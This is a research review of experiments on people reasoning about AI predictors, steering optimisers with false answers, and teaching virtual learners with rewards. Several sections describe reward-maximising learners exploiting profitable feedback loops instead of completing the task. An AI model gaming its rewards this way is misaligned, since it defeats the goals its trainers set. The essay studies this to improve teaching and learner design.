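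Naito and Shirado estimate that people with an AI predictor earned between 10.7% and 42.9% less than they would have if everybody had taken both boxes, depending on what the AI predicted. About 43% of them gave up $1, an average loss of 43 cents per person. This is 10.7% of the $4 that people get for taking both boxes when Box B is full, and 42.9% of the $1 that they get when it is empty. Some people gave up the dollar even with a random wheel instead of the AI, so the AI is responsible for only part of the loss.

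How the AI was presented made little difference. In Study 1 it was a robot whose eyes followed the cursor. In Study 2, half the participants first had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot that asked about an expensive purchase, luck and regret, then claimed to know what they would do next. The conversation had no detectable effect compared with the other half, who only read the words "AI system".

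### Whether these people were reasoning

Naito and Shirado interpret the choices as a shift from causal to evidential reasoning. A short calculation puts some pressure on this. Let q be the chance that the AI's prediction matches what the person does. Someone who treats her choice as evidence expects 3q dollars from taking only Box B. From taking both she expects

1 + 3(1 − q) = 4 − 3q.

Taking only Box B is better than taking both boxes when q is above 2/3. After choosing, but before seeing the result, people in Study 2 estimated how often the AI would match them. Their estimates averaged 62.1% without the chatbot and 62.9% with it. At 62%, taking only Box B is worth $1.86 and taking both is worth $2.14, so even a consistent evidential reasoner with the average belief should take both.

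Some people must have estimated the AI's accuracy at above two-thirds, and the calculation may work for them. But those who left the dollar behind did not give detectably higher estimates than those who took it. Naito and Shirado accept that belief in the AI's accuracy isn't enough to explain the choice. They propose that people also differ in how closely their actions match what they expect themselves to do.

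People's explanations give some support to Naito and Shirado's account. Those who took only Box B often mentioned the AI's prediction, while those who took both boxes more often described their choice as independent of it. People with higher AI literacy scores were also more likely to leave the dollar behind, which Naito and Shirado take as evidence that the choice doesn't simply come from a lack of understanding. But the scores came from people rating statements on a seven-point scale, so a high score may partly reflect confidence.

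In both sets of experiments, people turned down money that a selfish person who understood the payoffs would apparently take. Treiman and colleagues attribute this to intuition, while Naito and Shirado attribute it to a particular way of reasoning about the future. The choice to give up money in the bargaining experiments doesn't show whether people acted on intuition or reasoned about the future.

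The Newcomb experiments also show how much confusion to expect. Everyone in the first two studies had to pass a comprehension check, but 15% to 26% gave up a dollar even when a random device filled the box. If a similar share misread the instructions about training an AI, their confusion could account for a fair number of rejections. It would explain a difference between groups only if it were more common in the training group than in the control group, which is possible because the training instructions contain more to misread.

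### If mentioning an AI is enough

People can easily mistake an AI that learns from their choices for one that can predict those choices. Participants who hear that their responses will train an AI may think it is modelling them, and act like the person they want to appear to be. If that alone changes how they bargain, then comparing people who know about the training with people who don't measures the effect of thinking they are being modelled, and provides little evidence about whether they plan ahead.

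There are reasons to be cautious about this. People usually reject fewer offers when they face a computer, but *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports the opposite. So mentioning a machine has no single effect on bargaining, and what people think the machine is doing probably matters a good deal. In *Opting In?*, knowing about the AI also wasn't enough to change how people bargained.

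The effect in Newcomb's problem isn't specific to AI either. In one scenario in Study 3, a company has already decided whether to hire you, based on a prediction of whether you will interview elsewhere, so declining another company's interview can't change the decision. People were more willing to make such sacrifices when a human expert had made the prediction than when an AI had, with odds 1.67 times as high (p = 0.032). A bargaining experiment could use the same comparison by telling some people that a human beginner will study their responses to learn the game. If they reject as many offers as people training an AI, the explanation is teaching or being observed.

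Experience weakened the effect in Newcomb's problem without removing it. In Study 4, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result after each round. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, the share leaving the dollar behind fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last one. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15.3% who did so with a random generator in Study 2. Those people chose only once, so a random-generator group that also played five rounds would have been a better comparison. The result still suggests that a few rounds of feedback may not be enough to correct what people believe about an AI. In the bargaining experiments, people see what they have taught the AI only in the follow-up session, if at all.

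### Telling the explanations apart

The easiest improvement would be to ask people what they expect. Naito and Shirado had participants imagine playing 100 times and say how often the AI would match their choice. A bargaining experiment could ask how often the newly trained AI would accept $2 if someone offered it 100 times. If a participant who rejected every $2 offer answers "about 90", she has not understood that the AI copies her, whereas "almost never" would show that she at least knows what she has taught it. A second question, about which response would earn her more over both sessions, would identify people who knew that rejecting would earn them less and did it anyway. The questions would have to come after the bargaining, because asking them earlier could prompt people to think ahead when they otherwise wouldn't. Even then, some people may only work out the answer when asked.

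The offers people make in the follow-up session are also evidence. Someone who understands the copying and wants money should offer the smallest amount she reliably accepted herself. If she turned down every $2 offer and then offers the AI $2, she has either forgotten or never made the connection.

Responses to the lowest offers in the first session could also help show whether the change is planned. An AI that accepts $1 would let a participant keep $9 in the follow-up, so a planner has the strongest future reason to accept the most insulting offer. If the AI learned about each amount separately, she could reject $2 and $3 on principle, accept $1, and lose nothing in the follow-up. Hardly anyone would do this out of anger or a sense of fairness. The strategy would fail if the AI generalised from one amount to the next, so the experimenter would have to explain how it learns.

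None of this separates a person who plans for a fair AI from one who follows a fairness norm and happens to know what the AI will learn. Both reject $2, expect the AI to reject it, and know that rejecting it loses them money. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to set up the training so that rejecting unfair offers teaches the AI to accept them. Suppose the experimenter tells one group that the AI will do the opposite of whatever they do. Someone who wants the AI to refuse unfair splits must now accept $2 and reject $5, which no ordinary norm recommends, while someone following the fairness norm would still reject $2. A selfish planner, who accepted everything when the AI copied her, would now reject the smallest offers so that the AI accepts them from her later. Many people would get such an odd rule wrong, so this test would also need the questions about what they expect the AI to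 do.

Marking some rounds as practice that the AI never sees would be less confusing. Someone who rejects offers only to train the AI would have no reason to reject them in those rounds. If people rejected fewer offers in practice rounds, that would be hard to explain unless they were thinking about what the AI learns. An equal rejection rate would be less conclusive, since people in the 2024 experiments kept rejecting offers after the training had ended.

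Finally, researchers could tell one group that an AI will predict each of their responses and then delete the data. These participants would still have a machine record their responses and would still feel predicted, but they would not be training the AI. Any additional rejections in the training group would then depend on the AI learning.

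## Giving inaccurate answers to steer an algorithm

Participants in the bargaining experiments had to guess how the AI would learn, so nobody could work out which choices a participant who planned ahead should have made. Two studies from Aalto University in Finland avoid this problem. In both, people answered an algorithm's questions, and the researchers knew exactly how the algorithm picked the next question. A false answer could be more useful than a true one.

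Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, showed 21 people a hilly curve and asked them to help an algorithm find its highest point. The algorithm, called an optimiser, had no access to the curve. It selected positions along the horizontal axis one at a time, and the person reported the height at each by clicking on the screen. The score was the true height of the highest point the optimiser had selected so far, with the top of the curve counting as 100. A false answer could therefore raise the score only by changing which positions the optimiser selected next.

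### Why an exaggerated answer can help

After each answer, the optimiser estimates the height of the curve at every position and how uncertain each estimate is. Estimates near a position it has already queried stay close to the answer given there, and uncertainty is greatest in regions it has not queried. It then adds the estimate and the uncertainty at each position and queries the position with the largest sum. This rule favours positions that already look good and positions it has not tried.

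If the optimiser's settings stay fixed, its uncertainty depends only on which points the person was asked about, so a false answer can steer it only by changing its estimates.

Suppose earlier answers have revealed a hill about 60 high on the right. The real peak, 100 high, is on the far left, where the optimiser has made no queries. Its current query is in a dip between the two, where the true height is 20. On the right-hand hill, its estimate is 62 with an uncertainty of 6. If she answers truthfully, its estimate for the far left will be 30 with an uncertainty of 25. Each point she adds to her answer raises that estimate by half a point.

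| Her answer at the dip | Sum at the dip | Sum on the far left | Sum on the right-hand hill | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the truth) | 20 | 30 + 25 = 55 | 62 + 6 = 68 | Right-hand hill |
| 60 | 60 | 50 + 25 = 75 | 62 + 6 = 68 | Far left |
| 95 | 95 | 67.5 + 25 = 92.5 | 62 + 6 = 68 | The dip again |

Any answer between 46 and 90 makes the optimiser ask its next question on the far left. An answer above 90 defeats the purpose, because the dip then looks like the best place. The false answer of 60 does little lasting harm, because the optimiser then gets a true answer of 100 on the far left, which is higher. In the one-step formula, U is the optimiser's method of updating its estimates and choosing a question, and V is the true height at the place where it asks next.

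### Who steered, and how well

The participants had more technical training and education than most people. Eighteen of the 21 had a background in computer science, technology or engineering, and 16 had at least a master's degree. Nine reported good knowledge of Gaussian processes, the statistical method the optimiser used to make its estimates, and 12 reported poor knowledge. Every participant received a cinema ticket.

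After practising, each person worked through 10 curves with 10 questions each. In a second session, they practised again and then worked through 20 curves with 5 questions each. The screen showed the true curve, the optimiser's current estimate and a shaded band for its uncertainty. For comparison, Colella and colleagues ran the same optimiser on the same curves, starting from the same first question, and always answered with the true height.

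People scored higher than this truthful baseline overall (t = 4.1, p < 0.001), and their scores rose faster from question to question (t = 2.2, p = 0.031). The researchers do not state how many questions people saved. Only two participants scored below the baseline. One reported not understanding the task, and the other had given random answers in some sessions to see how the system behaved.

This is decent evidence that people gave false answers that helped. Someone who answered truthfully throughout would have scored about the same as the baseline, apart from clicking errors, and careless answers would be unlikely to raise scores across so many curves. But people could see the peak, unlike the optimiser, so the baseline was fairly easy to beat. The study doesn't compare people's answers with the best possible sequence, so we can't tell how much of the available gain they obtained.

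On a scale from 0 for the truth to 100 for the largest possible departure, the average answer was 19.7. Many answers seem to have been close to the truth and a minority far from it, although Colella and colleagues describe most as far from the true height. The standard deviation was 26.13, larger than the average, and the values were strongly skewed towards the high end and could not fall below zero. Moderate departures went with the best scores, as the example above would lead us to expect. But people chose how much to steer, so they may also have departed further from the truth on curves that were already harder.

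People who knew about Gaussian processes, the method the algorithm used, did not score detectably higher overall than those who didn't. They seemed to improve faster over the questions (p = 0.042), but this is weak evidence from a group of 21. Participants rated their own knowledge after the task, so some may have rated it higher because the task had gone well.

### How much planning the steering requires

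A person could do well at this task with a much simpler strategy, like the children's game of hot and cold. She answers high when the optimiser queries a point near the peak and low when it queries a point elsewhere. She only needs to believe that high answers lead to more queries nearby, and she never has to look at the uncertainty or compare possible answers.

A small pilot counts somewhat against this explanation. When Colella and colleagues removed the optimiser's estimate and uncertainty from the screen, people were much less able to steer it, though someone playing hot and cold wouldn't need that information. However, the researchers give no figures for the pilot, and the display may have helped people discover the hot-and-cold strategy.

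Individual answers could help distinguish people who plan from people who are playing hot and cold. Because the optimiser follows a known procedure, researchers can calculate where it would have asked its next question after a truthful answer. A planner should give a false answer when a truthful one would send the optimiser to the wrong hill, but has no reason to do so when a truthful one would lead it to the peak. Someone playing hot and cold would give false answers in both cases.

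On their project page, *interactive bayesian optimization*, the researchers define a steering user as one who learns a model of the system and gives untruthful feedback as part of a strategy to reach the goal earlier. The paper, however, measures only how far the answer is from the truth. That measure would count accidental errors as steering and miss users who planned their answers but found that the truth was the best one.

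Participants also had permission to lie. In the web demo of *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, which the researchers modified slightly from the original task, the instructions invite users to give a false height "if you think it will help the AI more" and explain that the AI uses each answer to decide where to ask next. If the participants in the study read the same thing, they did not have to come up with the idea of steering, overcome any reluctance to misreport, or realize that their answers affected later questions, but they still had to work out which false answer would help.

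Steering the optimiser is still an achievement, and the bargaining experiments could not measure this part of planning. But the participants were invited to steer, so the result doesn't show how often people would do so uninvited. Colella and colleagues cite a review by Amershi and colleagues (2014), which reports that users who are told only to supply data still try to guide the system's future predictions. A next experiment could leave out the invitation for half of the participants. Another could give half of them an optimiser that ignores uncertainty and check whether they change their answers to suit it.

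### Teaching as a sequence of answers

The example with the dip covers only the next question. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2019) works out what a teacher should do over several questions. The learner repeatedly picks an item from a set, asks about it, and receives a yes or no answer. The probability that it picks a given item equals the chance that the item is the best one, given the answers so far.

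They write the teacher's problem as a Markov decision process, a standard description of a series of choices in which each one affects the situation that follows. It has these parts:

- The state is the history of questions and answers, ending with the question the teacher now has to answer.
- The actions are the possible answers, yes and no.
- The transition to the next state consists of the learner updating its model with the answer and picking another question.
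- The reward at each step is higher when the learner asks about an item closer to what the teacher wants it to find.

If R₁ is the reward for the current question, R₂ for the next and so on, the teacher tries to maximise the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

up to the last step she considers. The number γ is at most 1, and a lower value gives less weight to later questions. Her answer can't affect R₁ because the learner has already asked that question. Only its effect on later questions matters, which is why the best answer may be false.

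In the researchers' illustration, ten items lie along a line with two peaks of relevance, the higher one on the right. The learner's first query is item 6, in the valley between the peaks. An honest teacher would say yes only 6% of the time. The planning teacher says yes because this makes the learner more likely to query an item near the higher peak next.

Planning two steps ahead can lead to a different answer from planning one. Suppose a user wants a system to find the word "penguin". The system first asks whether "fish" is relevant, and she will answer twice. The table lists the relevance of the two words the system asks about after "fish", with γ set to 1.

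| Answer to "fish" | Second question | Answer to it | Third question | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | "sparrow" (0.3) | No | "rock" (0) | 0.3 |
| No | "sparrow" (0.3) | Yes | "penguin" (1) | 1.3 |
| Yes | "seal" (0.6) | No | "beetle" (0.1) | 0.7 |
| Yes | "seal" (0.6) | Yes | "whale" (0.4) | 1.0 |

If "fish" has a relevance of 0.2, an honest person who says yes only to words above 0.5 says no twice and ends up at "rock". Someone who plans one step ahead says yes to "fish", because "seal" is better than "sparrow", and can reach a total of at most 1.0. Someone who plans two steps ahead truthfully says no to "fish" and then falsely says yes to "sparrow", which takes her to "penguin".

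Peltola and colleagues mostly model teachers who look one question ahead, because they do not expect human users to predict a system over long horizons. With 100 items and a learner that chooses partly at random, a teacher looking four questions ahead would have to consider 100 million paths for each possible first answer. Peltola and colleagues needed an approximation to simulate this.

They tested the idea by simulating 100 word searches, each with a new random set of 100 words, one of which was the target. A teacher who planned one step ahead led the learner to relevant words markedly faster than a truthful one, even though the learner took every answer at face value. Teachers who planned three or four steps ahead did better still when the learner expected such planning. These teachers were programs that knew exactly how the learner worked, so the simulations show what planning can achieve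 but don't show what people do.

### A learner that expects its teacher to plan

When a teacher plans, a learner that takes her answers literally will misread some of them. In the penguin example, it would conclude from the second answer that sparrows are relevant. Peltola and colleagues therefore built a learner that treats each answer as a choice made for its consequences. It assumes that the teacher gives answer y with a probability proportional to

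exp(β · Q(y))

where Q(y) is the total reward she can expect after that answer, and β describes how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0, she answers at random. As β grows, she almost always gives the answer with the higher Q. The learner doesn't know what she wants, so it considers the possible goals and favours those under which her answers would have been good choices.

An algorithm can learn from far fewer answers if it accounts for the person's planning. Suppose there are two unrelated items and the first is better. A learner that takes answers literally has to query both several times, because a yes to one gives no information about the other. But a perfect planner says yes to the first item only if she would rather have the learner query it than the second. A learner that accounts for this can identify the better item from a single answer.

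In the simulations, this learner did better than the literal learner with a planning teacher but much worse with a truthful one, because it interpreted truthful answers as attempts to steer it. Peltola and colleagues then combined both assumptions in a mixed learner, which estimates from the answers how likely the teacher is to be planning. With each teacher, the mixed learner performed about as well as the learner built for that teacher.

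Ten students and researchers also tested the mixed learner. Each person helped it find 20 target words, one at a time, and did the same with a literal learner, without knowing which was which. They answered up to 15 questions about whether a given word was relevant to the target. Each person received a cinema ticket and could earn another by getting the system to the target quickly enough. The mixed learner accumulated more reward than the literal learner, and the difference was clear after 12 questions (p < 0.01).

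This result doesn't establish that the ten people were planning, because the experiment compared two learners, not two ways of answering. Peltola and colleagues don't report how often people's answers were inaccurate. They also don't report the mixed learner's estimates of how likely these people were to be planning, which would have been the most direct evidence available.

The mixed learner might have done better even if everyone had answered honestly. The literal learner assumes that people answer partly by chance, saying yes three times in ten to a word with a relevance of 0.3. Real people are probably more decisive, and say yes when a word seems closer to the target than most other words would be. A learner that assumed answers reflect this kind of comparison would get more information from them, whether or not anyone was thinking about the next question.

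### When expecting a plan is a mistake

Different studies provide the evidence that people steer and that a learner benefits from expecting them to. Colella and colleagues found that people steer when invited to, but their optimiser treated every answer as accurate. Peltola and colleagues found a benefit from a learner that allows for planning, but they did not check whether their participants planned.

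Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give a general reason for caution about learners that expect to be taught. They compare a person who simply pursues a goal with one who acts so as to reveal the goal to a literal learner. They also compare a literal learner with one that assumes it is being taught. When person and learner share the same payoff, the four pairings have a fixed order, from best to worst, with ties possible:

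1. A teaching person and a learner that expects teaching.
2. A teaching person and a literal learner.
3. A person who isn't teaching and a literal learner.
4. A person who isn't teaching and a learner that expects teaching.

The proof has three steps. First, the learner that expects teaching is by definition the best response to a person who teaches. Second, by assumption, a person working with a literal learner does at least as well by teaching as by simply pursuing the goal. Third, the literal learner is the best response to a person who isn't teaching. Therefore, wrongly expecting teaching is never better than missing it, and is usually worse.

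A further analysis used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people walked through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Half were told that another person would learn from their route, and that this learner's points would be added to their own bonus. These people tended to cross several safe colours, or loop over safe tiles, to show that these were harmless. Yet an algorithm that expected the routes to teach identified the safe colours slightly less accurately than one that took the routes literally, though the difference was not statistically detectable.

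Differences between people are part of the explanation. The teaching model was a better description than the literal model for 70% of the people asked to teach, and the other 30% looked more like people just walking to the goal. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. That drop was too small to account for the result with real people, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

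A mixture of the two assumptions did not help in this experiment, although it had worked well for Peltola and colleagues. The tasks differed in that people on the grid were teaching another person with a whole route, while people in the word search were giving yes or no answers to a machine. With 60 people in one dataset and ten in the other, it is hard to know which result is more typical. For now, a designer has good reason to build a learner that considers whether a user may be steering, rather than one that assumes it.

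### Extensions to longer horizons and mistaken teachers

Neither of the Finnish user studies seems to have been directly replicated. Later researchers have mostly studied different problems. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) describes a learner that considers the teacher's intention, but its setting differs from the word search, in which the learner picks the questions. In *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents*, Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues (2024) study two partners searching for the peak of a function of two variables. The partners choose each point together, but each controls only one variable.

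Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, uses a mathematical model, without participants, to examine how far ahead a user would have to plan to make steering worthwhile. In one example, a listener wants calm music while she works, but songs by a favourite singer keep her listening longer. The service recommends whatever produces the most listening. Suppose she would stay for 10 tracks of the singer and 4 of calm music. If she always accepts calm music, the service has a reason to recommend it only if she accepts the singer less than 40% of the time, because at 40% the singer would also average 4 tracks (0.4 × 10).

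Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that there is a critical horizon, and that users who look less far ahead adapt to the algorithm's goal instead. This horizon can be long, but adding a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, shortens it substantially. So the success of people who looked perhaps one question ahead on a simple curve is weak evidence about whether they could steer a system that rewards only much longer plans.

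A more recent experiment, described in *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), used a learner that tries to improve the teacher's model of it instead of guessing her plan. The learner tracks what the teacher believes about it and adapts its feedback when it detects that she is mistaken. People taught this learner more informatively. They also rated its feedback the most useful, but did not report that teaching was detectably easier, and the researchers conclude that people weren't necessarily aware of teaching it better. If so, asking people whether they planned their answers could miss some of the ways a model of the learner affects what they do.

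## Teaching a virtual learner with rewards and punishments

People steering the optimiser could see its estimates on the screen, but someone who praises a dog or presses a reward button for a robot has to assume something about what the reward will do. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked what kind of learner people seem to have in mind when they give evaluative feedback, which means rewarding or punishing what a learner has just done. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, re-analysed the two original experiments and added five more. The learners were virtual dogs and, in one experiment, a virtual child. The researchers never called them AI, although learning algorithms controlled them in the last three experiments.

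### Two learners that use a reward differently

The first candidate is a reward-maximiser, which treats feedback as something to collect. It values an action by the feedback that follows at once plus the feedback it can earn afterwards:

Q(s, a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and f₀ is the feedback for that action. The later terms are the feedback for the actions that follow, assuming the learner earns as much as it can from then on. As in the word search, γ gives less weight to later rewards. The learner takes the action with the highest Q.

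The second candidate treats each reward as a comment on the action just taken. It considers all the behaviours the teacher might want, and favours those that would make her feedback likely:

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target) × P(target)

Suppose this learner is at a fork and starts out thinking left and right are equally likely to be correct. It assumes that the teacher praises a correct step nine times in ten and a wrong step one time in ten. After one "good dog" for going left, the probability that left is correct is 0.9. After two, it is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The learner uses praise only as evidence of which step is correct, so it has no reason to go back for more.

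When the task is a single action, such as pressing a lever, both learners end up doing the same thing. They differ when the learner can undo a step and repeat it. Suppose a teacher gives +1 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step back. A reward-maximiser gains 0.5 each time it steps back and then forward, so it keeps repeating those two steps and never reaches the goal. The learner that treats feedback as comments on its actions concludes that forward steps are right and backward steps are wrong, and walks to the goal.

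The reward-maximiser does this only if it gives enough weight to the future. When it is one step from the goal, finishing earns 1 and ends the game. Going back and forth for ever earns

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²).

When γ is 0.9, this is about 2.1, so the loop is worth more than the goal. When γ is below about 0.82, the learner goes to the goal instead. Programmers can prevent loops by lowering γ to make the learner short-sighted, but Ho and colleagues point out that such a learner also stops generalising usefully from one reward to later actions.

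A teacher can prevent loops in which the learner gains reward by stepping back and forth. She can punish a step back by more than she rewards a step forward, or reward the learner only for reaching the goal. Someone who planned with a reward-maximiser in mind should therefore give feedback that creates no such loops, or remove a loop when the learner finds it.

### Training dogs to stay out of the garden

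The experiments used a square of nine tiles. A dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach a house at the top right by walking up the left side and along the top, which takes four steps. The remaining four tiles are garden.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online trained a "school" of 24 different dogs. Each dog took one step, and together the dogs covered every possible step from every tile. After each step, the teacher gave feedback on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

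Ho and colleagues then combined each person's responses and examined how a learner would respond to them. Their two models describe learners, not teachers, so they compared which kinds of learner people's feedback could successfully train. A circuit up the path, across the top and back to the start through the garden earned an average of 1.20. When the researchers simulated a far-sighted reward-maximiser (γ = 0.99), it went into a loop when given the feedback of 38 of the 39 people.

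These figures assume that a shock exactly cancels a handful of treats, and people may not believe that. So the researchers also asked whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing. Of the 39 people, 35 thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises. The researchers used each person's own answers to judge the circuits through the garden, and they also counted any back-and-forth on the path that earned a reward both ways. They found at least one profitable loop in the feedback of 36 people.

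Many of these people had built a loop that, by their own account, a dog would find worthwhile. They answered the questions after training, so their answers show only what they could work out when asked. Even so, they had the belief they needed to foresee the problem but apparently didn't use it.

A biscuit is a more natural incentive than praise, and mixing the two on one scale could have confused people. Another 80 people therefore used either a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, or a purely verbal one. Profitable loops appeared for 36 of the 40 people on the physical scale and 35 of the 40 on the verbal one.

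The 39 original teachers mostly followed one of two patterns. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, which suits a learner that treats feedback as comments. Sixteen rewarded nearly any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. The other eight fell into several smaller groups. Ho and colleagues sorted people slightly differently in the 2015 analysis and found only one person whose feedback looked suited to a reward-maximiser.

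Rewarding every step on the path works badly with both learners. A reward-maximiser can walk back and forth and collect praise in each direction. A learner that treats feedback as comments gets the same comment on both directions, so it can't tell which way to go. Ho and colleagues suggest that people who rewarded every step may have meant to teach "stay on the path" before the rest of the task, or expected dogs to recognise path and garden as types of ground. But teaching in stages makes little sense with a new dog at every step, because no dog would get the second lesson. These teachers may instead have been following the instruction to keep the dogs on the path. Most of them did know about the goal, since only five had left out the house when describing the task beforehand.

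### When a learner exploits the rewards

People usually teach the same learner for a while, and might reduce their rewards as it improves. In the next experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did, although they all believed it was responding to them. It made no mistakes on the sixth and seventh days, and on the eighth it walked the circuit through the garden. The dog still earned an average of 0.67 for the circuit. With another 41 people, the dog made no mistakes for seven days before walking the circuit, and it earned only 0.19 for it, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

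These people had been lowering their rewards for correct steps along the path by about 0.05 a day, though the rewards were still about 0.4 at the end. The dog had never gone round the loop to collect rewards, so it had given them no reason to close the loop, although the slow decline could look like an attempt to do so.

The last three experiments tested this using virtual dogs or a virtual child that actually learned from the feedback, with 180 people in each experiment. Each person trained one learner for ten game days of up to ten steps, and expected a bonus that depended on how well the learner did alone afterwards. Of the six learning algorithms, four maximised reward, either by trial and error or by planning ahead with a map of the tiles. The other two treated feedback as comments rather than as reward.

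In simulations, a teacher could train all six algorithms in the time available by punishing moves backwards or into the garden and giving a large reward only for reaching the house along the path. A simulated teacher who also rewarded each correct step succeeded mainly with the two algorithms that treated feedback as comments.

Real people got results much like the second teacher's. They taught the whole task to the learners that treated feedback as comments, but often failed with the reward-maximisers. Those learned to stay on the path, then collected rewards there instead of going into the house. In general, people did worse at training the algorithms that were better at maximising reward.

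Teachers did not, on average, change their feedback when the learner exploited it. In the first of these experiments, they rewarded steps along the path about as much for reward-maximisers as for the other learners, and slightly more for the reward-maximisers that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting the feedback. All the learners in that experiment made random moves a fifth of the time, which could have hidden the problem. The second experiment removed the random moves, but people still didn't cut their rewards and, if anything, gave reward-maximisers a little more for steps near the house. When the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet, feedback again did not detectably depend on the type of learner.

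Ho and colleagues report these results as group averages, so a few people may have noticed the loop and closed it. But the average reward for steps along the path did not fall further with the reward-maximisers, as it should have if many people had done so.

### Rewards for what comes next

The learners described so far credit a reward to a step they have already taken. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), in *Teachable robots*, report that people also give rewards before an action, to encourage the learner to carry it out.

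Suppose a virtual robot in a kitchen has just put down a spoon and turned towards a bowl. The teacher wants it to pick up the bowl and presses the reward button. If the algorithm credits the reward to the last completed action, the robot becomes more likely to put down spoons. The teacher is looking ahead in one sense, because she has thought about the robot's next move instead of only grading its past actions. But she misunderstands the update rule and assumes that the learner will connect the reward with what it is about to do.

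Designers can make a virtual learner easier to teach well by having it show what it is about to do. The MIT Media Lab's project page for this research, *Sophie's Kitchen*, recommends that a learner use its gaze to indicate its next action. It also reports that a learner designed around people's teaching tendencies learned faster and more effectively. The faster learning shows that the designers understood how people use rewards, but it isn't evidence that the teachers understood the learner.

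### Feedback that depends on how well the learner already does

A teacher's reward can also depend on what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found that people's numerical feedback is influenced by the learner's current policy, meaning its rule for choosing an action in each situation. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the researchers tracked the feedback people gave as they watched learners follow preset policies that were good, average or bad.

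MacGlashan and colleagues connect this kind of feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect from s if it behaves as usual from the start. This V differs from the one in the first section, which was the value a teacher puts on the trained learner. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse an action is than the learner's usual behaviour.

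For example, suppose a dog can stay where it is, walk to the porch, or enter the house, and these choices are worth 0, 4 and 10. Each choice ends the day. The table shows how the advantage changes as the dog learns.

| What the dog usually does | V(s) | Advantage of reaching the porch | Advantage of entering the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays put | 0 | +4 | +10 |
| Stays put half the time, otherwise reaches the porch | 2 | +2 | +8 |
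| Reaches the porch half the time, otherwise enters the house | 7 | −3 | +3 |
| Always enters the house | 10 | −6 | 0 |

At first, the trainer praises the dog for reaching the porch because it is an improvement. Once the dog can do better, the trainer scolds it for stopping there. The trainer also gives less praise for entering the house as the dog comes to do it every time. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar pattern, in which a person gives a large reward for a small improvement and stops once the learner does it consistently.

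The declining rewards in the dog experiments only partly fit this pattern. The advantage of each correct step is zero for a dog that takes the correct route every time, but people who had watched seven perfect days were still giving rewards of about 0.4. If their rewards had fallen to match the advantage, the profitable loops would have disappeared, because correct steps would have earned nothing and wrong steps would have earned a negative reward.

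This dependence suggests that teachers keep track of the learner's present state, θ, even if they are wrong about its update rule, U. Their explicit judgements also suggest this. When people rated the improving dog after each game day, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability in the 2019 analysis by Ho and colleagues. They were worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before, with a correlation of 0.44, although the 2015 analysis of the same 37 people had put this at 0.85.

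But a teacher can keep track of the learner without planning. Someone who has just watched ten dogs perform badly will probably be impressed by a mediocre one and rate it generously, without considering how the rating will affect its learning. To distinguish this from planning, researchers could show everyone the same sequence of good and bad performances and tell half of them that the learner has stopped learning. If that half's feedback still depended on how each performance compared with the previous ones, contrast alone could explain much of it. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest studying how people model a learner's policy and how that model differs from the actual policy.

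### A model of a human pupil, or a habit of commenting

The dog trainers may have been planning with a mental model of learning (U) that fits human pupils, or they may have been commenting out of habit. Either would produce the feedback seen in the first experiment.

Using praise as a comment makes sense when the pupil is a person. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that evaluative feedback works best as information about the value of an action. In one of their examples, a mother smiles encouragingly at a toddler who is struggling to open a box, then leaves. The toddler keeps trying and eventually succeeds. If she had been trying to earn smiles, she would have lost interest when they stopped. People who have mostly taught other people therefore have good reason to expect a few comments to be enough.

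A teacher who keeps rewarding a dog that repeatedly turns back could still be planning. If she thinks the dog has misunderstood her, the obvious remedy is to make her feedback clearer by praising the forward step more warmly. But then the loop earns the dog more reward, so it turns back again, and she praises the next forward step even more. This could explain why learners that planned ahead received higher rewards, though the difference was small and other explanations are possible.

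Teachers kept up the praise for a long time, which counts against planning. A planner would have predicted that a well-praised dog would walk into the house, and that prediction kept failing for up to ten game days. The failure was fairly plain with the dogs that made no random moves. A teacher who was checking her predictions should eventually have tried something else, such as withholding the praise.

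Knowing the update rule doesn't guarantee that a person will use it, either. Ho and colleagues note that profitable loops are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies reward-maximising learners. These people have roughly the right U, but they presumably haven't simulated what the learner would do with a whole set of rewards.

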